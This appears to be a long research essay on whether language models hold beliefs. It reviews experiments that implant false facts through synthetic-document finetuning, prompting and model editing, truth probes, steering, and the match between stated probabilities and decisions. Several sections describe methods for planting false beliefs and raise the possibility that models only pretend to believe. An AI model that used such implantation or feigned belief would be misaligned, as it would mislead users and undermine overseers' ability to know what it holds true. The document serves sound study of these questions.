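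Even a finetuned model might only be pretending to believe a new fact, and *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that current tests can't rule this out. It suggests using harmful claims as a partial remedy, because a model may refuse to pretend to believe those. Slocum and colleagues similarly put models in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. For the subtle claims and the events before the end of the training data, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than a finetuned model did.

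They also varied how the training data presented the claims. Finetuning still implanted all but the egregious claims when every synthetic document began with a note labelling the document false. But when they finetuned a model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that a claim was true, the model stopped asserting the claim once those instructions were gone. So learning to pretend seems to leave a model in a different state from learning the claim, at least for claims it finds plausible.

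Holding a claim more firmly is not always better evidence of believing it. On Helton's view, a state that can't change in response to strong evidence isn't a belief at all. When the experimenters pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the finetuned models usually found a vague way to keep both the facts and the claim. They gave up the claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the unedited model was about as easily swayed when the search returned the false account. Deference to search results explains both changes, so the finetuned models' change is not clear evidence of proper revision.

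The AlphaEdit results lack a check that the edited models held the new facts, so they are not clear evidence that the models failed to integrate them. Slocum and colleagues report that the method did poorly across the board and often got only one aspect of a claim into the model, so the models may not have held the facts they failed to use. AlphaEdit also suits simple associations, such as a country and its capital, better than a narrative about how bakers work.

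The false law of gravity passes a premise check, but the model both uses the law and rejects it. The model must still have had some grasp of the true law to recognize the error. In this it resembles Lewis, who relied on different fragments of his beliefs about Nassau Street in different situations. Marley-Payne would presumably say that the model believes the false law relative to calculating and disbelieves it relative to criticizing. That seems better than saying simply that the model believes the law or that it doesn't, though it would be more convincing if we could predict which tasks belong together.

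The difficulty of implanting such claims may be evidence of how models store true facts. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the unedited model found each false claim compared with the true one. On most of their tests, this measure accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claim was implanted. If a model stored its facts in isolation, it might accept a new law of gravity as readily as a new result in a Kansas referendum. The true law is connected to facts about planets, tides and satellites, which may make it harder to replace. But it also appears far more often in the training data, and that alone could explain the difference.

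### Do implanted facts look true inside the model?

To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's internal activity to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original truth as false, whether the claim had been implanted by prompting or finetuning. The egregious claims were again the exception.

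They then tried a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, finetuning it on 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They added 20 topics with no implanted facts, trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested each probe on the one left out. The probes recognized most of the implanted false facts as false. But they missed all the false claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events before it, so probes of this kind found no consistent difference between those claims and true ones.

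A probe can classify an implanted fact as false even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one of the strict probes seems to have relied partly on whether a statement sounded normal. It also responded to features linked to hypothetical scenarios, so the model might have been storing some implants as something like suppositions. The prompting results are a reason to be cautious about the opposite classification too. When questioned, the model abandoned facts that the ordinary probe had classified as true.

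### Did the documents already state the conclusions?

The synthetic documents elaborated on narratives that included implications of each claim, so a model could appear to infer a consequence when it was only recalling one from the documents. For example, if one of 40,000 documents mentions that bakeries replace their ovens often because of the heat, a model can recall this when someone asks about maintenance budgets.

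Slocum and colleagues' own examples show that this danger is real. One of the false claims is that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, an effect the narrative calls "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring". The narrative adds that high-frequency trading firms build the effect into their algorithms and that one hedge fund improved its predictions by 23% this way. When asked in a downstream task to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm, the finetuned model proposed building in the effect, which the narrative had already said trading firms do.

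In another example, a university committee wants to know whether finance students should take more courses in psychology and neuroscience. The finetuned model recommended them because of the supposed effect and cited the hedge fund's 23%. University courses don't appear in the narrative, so this answer required at least one further inference, though that inference may already have been in one of the documents.

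The grading makes it harder to tell whether a model's other answers changed to fit the new fact. The judge graded Fermi estimates on whether they stated specific details of the false claim as fact, not on the number the model reached. One question asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect as a reason for interest in such programs and estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't use the effect and estimated $23.4 million. Under the judge's instructions, the prompted model's answer should count as using the false fact, although the fact made no visible difference to the estimate. The finetuned model also cited the effect and estimated $66 million, but a single answer can't show whether the effect was the reason for the higher figure.

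The experimenters also left out any answer the judge marked as ambiguous, which could inflate a score. Suppose four of a model's 40 estimates mention the false fact, one mentions the truth, and the rest mention neither. The model would score 80%, even though only a tenth of its estimates mentioned the false fact.

Finetuning can also make a model bring up a fact where it isn't needed. After a basic version of the training on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when asked how regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases in general. Such a model will do well on tests that look for mentions of the fact, whether or not it reasons from the fact. Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced these unneeded mentions, but did not eliminate them, by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker.

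Slocum and colleagues' most useful evidence on this question comes from an experiment that kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same narrative. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the generality scores. The paraphrases already contained the narrative's implications, so the generality tests must have covered more than those. The researchers conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with what it already knows. But varied documents also cover more of the possible consequences, so the same result would be expected if the objection were right.

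A defender of model beliefs can reply that people also read about many of the consequences of their beliefs, and that a model's ordinary training data contains many consequences of Moscow's being the capital. This is a fair point about whether the final state is a belief, because if a state supports enough varied conclusions, it may not matter how it came to do so. But Stich's criterion is about what a belief *could* lead to, including conclusions nobody has ever written down, and a list of remembered consequences would not include those.

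An experimenter could search the documents and keep only questions whose answers appear in none of them, much as Yang and colleagues did with two-hop questions. The questions could also include conclusions that the new fact makes likely but does not entail. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines, for example, whether a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 becomes more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

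A cleaner test could follow Stich's example of the linguistics student, who had to combine a rule with an arbitrary conditional about Chomsky. One could tell the model in its prompt that a key is in the red box if professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F and in the blue box if they bake them at 350°F, then ask where the key is. No training document could contain the answer, so the model would have to use its stored fact as a premise. Repeating this with many unrelated conditionals would come fairly close to testing whether the fact can combine with almost any other belief.

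### Making a prompted fact behave like a stored one

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) largely avoid the objection about documents in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They finetuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, a labeled slot in the prompt gave the false fact that the document presupposed. They then put a new false fact in the slot and questioned the model about it. None of the training documents was about that fact, so the model had to work out its consequences itself.

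They measured a *belief rate*, the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact and never mentions the slot or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, this model came close to models finetuned on the particular fact, except for facts about events after the end of the training data. It had no knowledge of those events, so it tended to attribute the facts to its prompt. It was also less robust than the individually finetuned models when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

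The belief rate is a questionable measure of belief, because it counts citing a source as a failure. If Stich's student said "According to my textbook, *r* holds, so Chomsky is mistaken", she would still have drawn a conclusion from *r*. When the original Qwen went along with a fact in the slot, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, which is why its rate was so low. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how the model presents the fact rather than how widely it can reason from it.

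Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to penalize mentions of the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that training a model against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. As a separate check, they translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the slot, but in the trained models the counts for the same fact were similar to those for a true one.

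### Supplied facts against stored ones

In practice, people who correct a model usually give it true facts, often several at once, and need it to reason from all of them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested whether models can do this on 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. A typical general-knowledge question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister has to answer using the new fact that Keir Starmer holds the office.

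They first asked each model ten times about each fact a problem required, and counted the fact as known if the most common answer was right. They then supplied the facts the model lacked and posed the problem. To pass, the model had to give the right answer and use every required fact in its written reasoning. The table shows how often models passed on the general knowledge questions.

| Model | Nothing supplied | Missing facts in the prompt | Finetuned on the missing facts |
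|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | not tested |

Feng and colleagues describe these as cases of conflict between supplied and stored knowledge, but their definition covers any fact the model failed to recall. Many of the general facts were probably newer than the models' training data. When an event is missing from that data, the model has no old belief about it to replace, so the scores don't measure how hard stored facts are to correct. A better comparison would separate facts the model lacked from facts it had wrong.

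The requirement to use every fact may also be too strict. When Qwen3 1.7B had the missing facts, letting it think at length raised its accuracy in mathematics from 57.6% to 75.6%, but the share of its solutions that used every required fact fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. A model is unlikely to get so much better at mathematics by skipping necessary steps, so the grading probably missed steps that the model had taken or accepted only one of several routes to the answer.

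Supplying facts helped less in programming, where GPT-4.1 mini went from 35.9% to 36.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in 77% of the programming problems but solved only 40.6%, so much of the difficulty lay in writing a working program. Feng and colleagues also warn that supplying facts can make a model do worse. When they added only a question's own missing facts to the prompt and the model did no extra thinking, the declines were small enough to be due to chance. Irrelevant facts did more harm to Qwen3 1.7B, which fell from 83.6% to 22.2% on the general questions when the prompt also contained the facts missing from hundreds of other questions. GPT-4.1 mini did not decline.

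The last two columns of the table show the most interesting result on integration. Putting the facts in the prompt raised the Qwen models' scores from about 5–10% to about 80%, but finetuning the models on the same facts made practically no difference. Synthetic document finetuning may have succeeded where this failed because Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 varied documents for each claim, and they found that variety was what improved generality. Finetuning on a narrower set of statements may teach a model to repeat a fact without enabling it to use the fact elsewhere, as happened with Russ and Hay. Or the finetuning may not have taught the Qwen models the facts at all. Asking the finetuned models about each single fact again would distinguish these explanations, since only a model that now answers correctly has a fact it isn't using.

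## What can measurements inside the model show about its beliefs?

When a model draws many correct conclusions from a fact, its answers may not show whether one stored state supports them all or the model learned each one separately. Some researchers therefore look inside the network, usually with probes.

### How a truth probe works

As a model reads a sentence, each layer of the network represents each word as a long list of numbers. To train a truth probe, an experimenter runs many true and false statements through the model and records one list for each, usually the list for the last word in a late layer. Information flows only forward through a sentence, so the list for an earlier word couldn't reflect the whole statement. The probe then learns to sort the lists into true and false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability that a statement is true as

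*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), with *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list, *w* gives a weight to each number in it, and *b* is a constant. If the list had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned the weights 1.5 and 0.5 with *b* = 0, then *s* would be 2.5 and *p* about 0.92. Researchers call *w* a truth direction, because the probe is more confident that a statement is true the further its list lies in that direction.

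The probe's only input is the model's internal activity, so if it correctly classifies statements that were not in its training set, that activity must contain information at least correlated with truth. But the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle does not believe them and invests according to his own predictions.

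Training a network to predict text can teach it to distinguish true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced one way this could happen in a one-layer network. In its training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so telling them apart helped the network predict what came next. A truth direction that arises this way may serve the network more as a sign of what kind of text it is reading than as a judgment about each statement.

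### Two early probes that failed

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two early truth probes and tested them on a Meta model with 33 billion weights. One, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, was trained on thousands of labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. It did fairly well on subjects it wasn't trained on. But nearly all the statements were affirmative, so Levinstein and Herrmann also tried negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers of the network. Guessing would score about 50%.

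| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 20% on the negated scientific facts, so these probes had picked up something between truth and the content of the affirmative sentence. They improved only a little after training on both the affirmative version of every test statement and negations about another subject.

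The other probe, by Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a feature that behaves as truth should across a statement and its negation. If the probe gives the statement a probability *p*₊ and the negation *p*₋, training minimizes

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe can bring both terms to 0 by giving every affirmative statement 1 and every negated one 0, whether or not they are true. Burns and colleagues adjusted the data to prevent this, but the probe in Levinstein and Herrmann's version still learned to do it. In the last layer, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. Its accuracy was 50 to 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because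 a probe that is wrong more than half the time can be read in reverse.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. An experimenter can only label statements whose truth is settled, and among those, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that appear in textbooks or are easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these other properties would pass the same tests. Logical consistency doesn't single out truth either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

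Later probes did better. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) cite several studies, including *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the early problems. They also describe a finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that models have two truth directions, one that works in general and one that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This would help explain the early failures, since a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart. But Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues argue in *Truth as a Trajectory* that linear probes still tend to learn surface patterns in the wording rather than the structure of the model's reasoning.

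### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief. For each condition, the table gives an example of a state that would fail it.

| Condition | Requirement | A state that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | One that counts affirmative statements as true and negated ones as false |
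| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements | One that counts both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false |
| Uniformity | The same representation of truth works for different subjects | One that works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output | One that predicts truth for the probe but has no effect on what the model writes |

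A state can meet each condition more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because they think that true beliefs should explain much of a model's success and that we have to identify some of its true beliefs before we can recognize its false ones. They admit that uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but a single probe couldn't detect them.

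Mendozza and Søgaard have since tested all four conditions, using linear probes on the network's main stream of activity and on individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity. The models also met the use condition, because pushing their activity along the probe's direction, called steering, reliably changed their later behavior. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including an undemanding form of functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do.

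The result on uniformity needs careful interpretation, because a probe can make a model's representation of truth look uniform when it is not. Suppose a model represented truths about cities along one direction and truths about plants along another. A probe trained on both subjects could add the two directions and classify both kinds of statement, even though the model had no general representation of truth. Accuracy on a subject left out of the probe's training would be much better evidence of a general representation.

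### Is a state that steers the output a premise?

The use condition comes closest to Stich's inferential integration. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella, but when the experimenter shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it recommends the newspaper. The model wasn't asked whether umbrellas keep people dry, so it seems to have used the representation as a premise.

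One changed recommendation falls far short of what Stich required of a belief. Altering the visual system's record of binocular disparity would also change what a viewer believes about depth, but Stich classed that record as a subdoxastic state, not a belief. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to alter the model's representation of umbrellas and then check whether its answers change on varied topics, such as shop sales, wet dogs and what to pack for Scotland.

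Real steering experiments can be narrower than the one with the umbrella. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. A model judged whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true while the experimenters shifted its activity toward "false". If the answer changes, the state helps the model report whether a statement is true. A fact about Moscow could easily pass that test even if the model didn't connect it to anything else it knows.

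It could also pass many tests of coherence, since a model could accept every rewording of the fact and reject its negation without using the fact in any inference. The coherence condition would be closer to integration if it covered statements that follow only when the fact is combined with another, such as "The capital of Dostoyevsky's country is Moscow". If a probe classified that statement as false, the model would have failed to connect the facts, but if the probe classified it as true, we still wouldn't know whether the model had inferred it or remembered it.

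Another difficulty is that a truth probe reads the model's response to a sentence in the prompt. In Chalmers's terms, that response is an active judgment, whereas a fact stored in the weights is at best a standing belief. When someone asks about Dostoyevsky's country, the prompt doesn't contain the sentence "Moscow is the capital of Russia", so there may be no list of numbers for the probe to read or the experimenter to change. The umbrella experiment has the same problem, and Herrmann and Levinstein present it only as a simplified illustration. To carry it out, researchers would have to find where the model uses what it knows about umbrellas.

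### Withdrawn judgments

People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable too. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and Savcisens, 2025) reported that changing which statements count as true could flip up to 40% of a model's truth judgments about word definitions. A revised version, retitled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 open models and measures stability inside and outside the models.

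For the outside measurement, Dies and colleagues asked each model whether true statements were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the model a list of 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some of these were about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The withdrawal rate is the share of true statements the model accepted at first but not after reading the list. The table shows the median rate across the models.

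| Statements in the list | Locations of cities | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |

These rates are surprisingly high for facts as ordinary as where a city is. Some of the withdrawn statements were already doubtful, such as "A violin is a string", or one placing Lima in the United States, which is true only of Lima, Ohio. A long list of made-up places might also lead a model to treat the question as being about a made-up world. But if a model gives up half of what it accepted because of irrelevant nonsense, its judgments are much less stable than a person's usually are.

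To measure belief inside the models, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labeled as true, then counted how many factually true statements it no longer classified as true. The median rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medical facts and 8% for words. These low rates don't show that the models still believed what they denied in their answers, because the models didn't read the list before the statements the probe classified. The retraining changed only the probe, and the models' activity stayed the same. A better comparison would keep the original probe and apply it while the model was reading a true statement after the list. If the probe still classified the statement as true when the model denied it, that would be some evidence that the model still believed it.

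### Does looking inside require behavior?

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes unless researchers ground them in behavior. One reason is that researchers may project their own concepts onto the network. In the work on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers trained them to detect black and white pieces or "my" pieces and "yours". Similarly, a probe trained to detect truth might instead have detected what experts widely believe.

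Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Michael Bratman uses "acceptance" for treating something as settled for practical purposes without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial. Acceptance could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions about as well as belief could. In people, we tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, because a belief responds to evidence and persists across settings, while the lawyer's acceptance depends on what is at stake and lapses outside the courtroom. For example, the usual probe classified facts implanted by prompting as true, but the model dropped them when questioned.

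Friedman and Duede propose studying what models do across many kinds of conversation, varying their training, prompts, tools and memory of earlier exchanges. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through their own electric fields. Scientists had mapped the fish's responses to signals that covered the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to realize that prey produce much more local signals. When they tested local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

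Behavior seems the right place to begin, because we can't look for the state behind an inference until we know which inferences a model makes. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models was that there was little behavior to observe. That reason is weaker now that models write programs, search the web and send email.

But behavior may not distinguish a model that uses one stored fact in ten inferences from one that has memorized ten conclusions, a difference that matters on Stich's account. Changing the circumstances is also less informative with a model than with a person because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the model can base its answer on anything in the prompt. If an experimenter raises the stakes by mentioning a sick patient, the model may answer more cautiously, whatever it believes, because cautious answers usually follow such a remark.

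The disagreement is smaller than Friedman and Duede's title suggests. They accept that studying models' internals is worthwhile and deny only that it provides most of the answer. Their test for acceptance could use a probe, if someone applied it to the same statement while varying the stakes and the evidence separately, though they doubt that anyone yet knows how to build the right data. Steering already combines internal and behavioral methods, because the experimenter changes something inside the model and then observes its behavior.

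### Changing one fact and checking every inference

The most direct internal test of integration would be to change a single stored fact and check whether all the inferences that depend on it change too. Suppose an experimenter edits a model's weights so that it treats Kazan as the capital of Russia. The model should then name Kazan as the capital of Dostoyevsky's country and say that the Russian capital is on the Volga, which is true of Kazan but not of Moscow. Questions like the one about the river are important because the edit might only have taught the model to write "Kazan" in place of "Moscow". Answers that don't depend on the capital of Russia, such as the population of Moscow or the capital of France, should stay the same.

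The result could be a simple difference:

selective change = share of dependent answers that change to fit − share of unrelated answers that change.

In a hypothetical example, if 40 of 50 dependent answers change and 2 of 50 unrelated ones do, the selective change is 0.80 − 0.04, or 0.76. If only 5 dependent answers change, the selective change is only 0.06, and the edit has changed little beyond the answer to the direct question. An in-prompt control would then show whether the edited model can still make the inferences.

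A model that uses what it knows in inference could still get a low score, for two reasons. The edit may have missed the place where the model normally stores the fact, as may have happened in the early experiments on GPT-J. Or the model may have learned some of the conclusions separately, just as someone who forgot which city was the Russian capital might still remember that the president works in Moscow.

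Removing a fact from a model would test whether the model can infer it from its other beliefs, which is also part of Stich's criterion. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which a model takes directly from its training data, from implicit ones, which it reconstructs by combining other information. If a model lost the explicit fact about Moscow but inferred it again from where the Russian government sits, the attempt to delete the fact would have failed, but Stich would count the result as evidence of integration.

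An experimenter could also temporarily replace the model's internal state for "Russia" with the one for "France" while it answers questions about Dostoyevsky's country, much as Shi inserted the state for "Japan". If the capital became Paris, the currency the euro and the official language French, the model would be using a single state as a premise in three different inferences. If only some groups of answers changed, such as all those about travel but none about history, the model would look more like Marley-Payne's picture of a mind with several separate clusters of beliefs.

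## Do a model's judgments and decisions fit a single belief?

Stich's criterion is about the conclusions a belief can lead to, but on Stalnaker's definition beliefs also combine with desires to guide action. The belief that it will rain can lead one person to take an umbrella and another to leave the garden hose in the shed, depending on what they want.

Suppose a model puts the chance of some event at 60%, and someone offers it a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. The model declines, even though its own estimate makes the bet worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. The 60% may have been only a plausible number to write, with no connection to the model's decisions, but the model may also have been avoiding risk or have misread the odds. People turn down favorable bets too, and we don't conclude that they have no opinion about the event.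 We need many decisions about many events to tell these explanations apart.

### One hidden number for each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from the interpretationist idea that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts what it does. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the medical domain, each case is a patient's profile, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and the model judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is the game Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves. The model reads a game from the point of view of a player who isn't a werewolf and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third domain, the model reads about a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced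 the higher average response.

Three of the 16 questions ask how likely something is, once as a number and twice as multiple choice. The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these lets the model choose its own probability threshold, and the other 12 set four different thresholds, each in three equivalent ways. For one threshold, the prompt tells the model to screen if the chance of disease is at least 33.3%, or says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offers the two-to-one bet. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, so anyone who simply maximizes the expected payoff should decide the same way all three times.

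Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief about a case. The chance that it makes a positive decision (*a* = 1), such as to screen or to accept the bet, is

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and β is positive. Each decision question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in a domain. Each case has its own *z*, which has to serve for all 16 questions. If α were 1.4 and β were 2 for the two-to-one bet, the model would accept it about 90% of the time when *z* is 0.6, half the time when *z* is 0.33, and 5% of the time when *z* is 0.1.

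The formula allows a higher *z* only to make every positive decision more likely, which is how a degree of belief should work. Without this restriction, the hidden number would explain nothing, because a single number can reproduce any behavior if, for example, each of its first 16 digits encodes the answer to one question. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

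### How well one number predicts the answers

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction ranks a patient the model chose to screen above one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

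The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula in new situations. They fitted it to two of the three ways of setting the standard and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains. The strongest models remained highly predictable when both the wording and the domain were new. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than on familiar questions.

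These results may explain the declined bet. α and β determine the value of *z* at which a model is equally likely to accept or decline. For the two-to-one bet this value should be one third, but weaker models often required a higher value for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. A model that required 0.7 would decline at 60%. It would be ignoring the payoffs it was given, or avoiding risk, but we could still use its degree of belief to predict which bets it would take. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder plot these values, came closest to the instructed standards, and wording had little effect on its decisions.

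A bank's credit-scoring program would also pass this test, since it calculates one score for each applicant and compares it with a cutoff. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. But programmers designed the bank's program to use a single score, whereas nobody designed a language model to base its bets, votes and screening decisions on a single number.

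Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, which may account for some of the coherence. A model can write down an estimate of 15%, compare it with the 33.3% in the instructions, and decline. Its decisions might fit a single number less well if it had to answer without reasoning first.

### Branching a model partway through its reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's belief about a case is settled before it starts reasoning. They had DeepSeek V3.2 and a mid-sized Gemma model reason about 30 cases in each domain, five separate times per case, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, each time independently.

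Answers about the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning, and differences in the reasoning typically explained about half of the variation. In a larger version with all 16 questions, likelihood answers also predicted a model's decisions better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. Likelihood answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value.

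Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same prompt can reach different degrees of belief about one patient, and each can then act on its own degree of belief. This raises the question of whether the model or the particular conversation holds the belief. It also limits what *z* can represent, since part of *z* is not stored anywhere in the model before the question arrives.

### Betting against a stated probability

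Earlier experiments found a much poorer fit between models' judgments and decisions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence either from the probabilities it gave to the answers "T" and "F" or by asking it for a number. They then showed the model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favored, and in many tests the GPT models bet against their own confidence more than half the time.

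Most of the models could bet correctly. When the event was a fair coin toss and the market probability of heads was 25% or 75%, all but one model chose the right side every time. Their bets on real events were not random either, since each model mostly chose the same side under two different rules for valuing money.

Some of these errors may come from confusing a likely outcome with a good bet. If a model assigns an event a 60% probability and the market price implies 80%, the profitable bet is against the event. A model that bets on the event is choosing the outcome it considers more likely, so its belief affects the decision, but in the wrong way. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

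In another experiment, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A model that acts on its confidence should search more often when it is less confident. Pal and colleagues scored how consistently models did this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that searching always became rarer as confidence rose. Most scores were positive but far from 1, and two combinations of model and confidence measure scored about 0.

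They also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would defend the answers they were confident in and give up the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini 2.5 models did no better than much smaller open models. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies. Calibration was only weakly correlated with whether a model acted on its confidence, averaging 0.17 across the experiments.

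Pal and colleagues concede that their methods may not have measured the confidence the models acted on. The three methods gave different results, so they can't all have accurately measured one underlying belief.

### Does the decision reveal more than the stated probability?

Researchers can test a model's stated probabilities against its decisions without assuming anything about its preferences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model states a 30% probability for patients in two groups, but diagnoses the condition in one group and rules it out in the other. If the condition turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities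 left out.

The experimenters tested four models on four medical tasks, with 200 patients in each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decisions contained information about the patients' real condition that its stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

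They also checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model toward decisions that make more sense if the patient is sick. It clearly did in nine combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no change at some levels of probability. In one, Llama on feverish children, the decisions sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

A model can act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other. If it puts a patient's chance of disease at 20% if he smokes and 10% if he doesn't, and the chance that he smokes at 50%, it should put his overall chance of disease at 15%. Yamin and colleagues found that language models typically broke this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical model did, and that the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities did not necessarily follow the rule more closely. An earlier version of the paper on betting,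 *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, also reported incoherence in how models revise their probabilities after new evidence.

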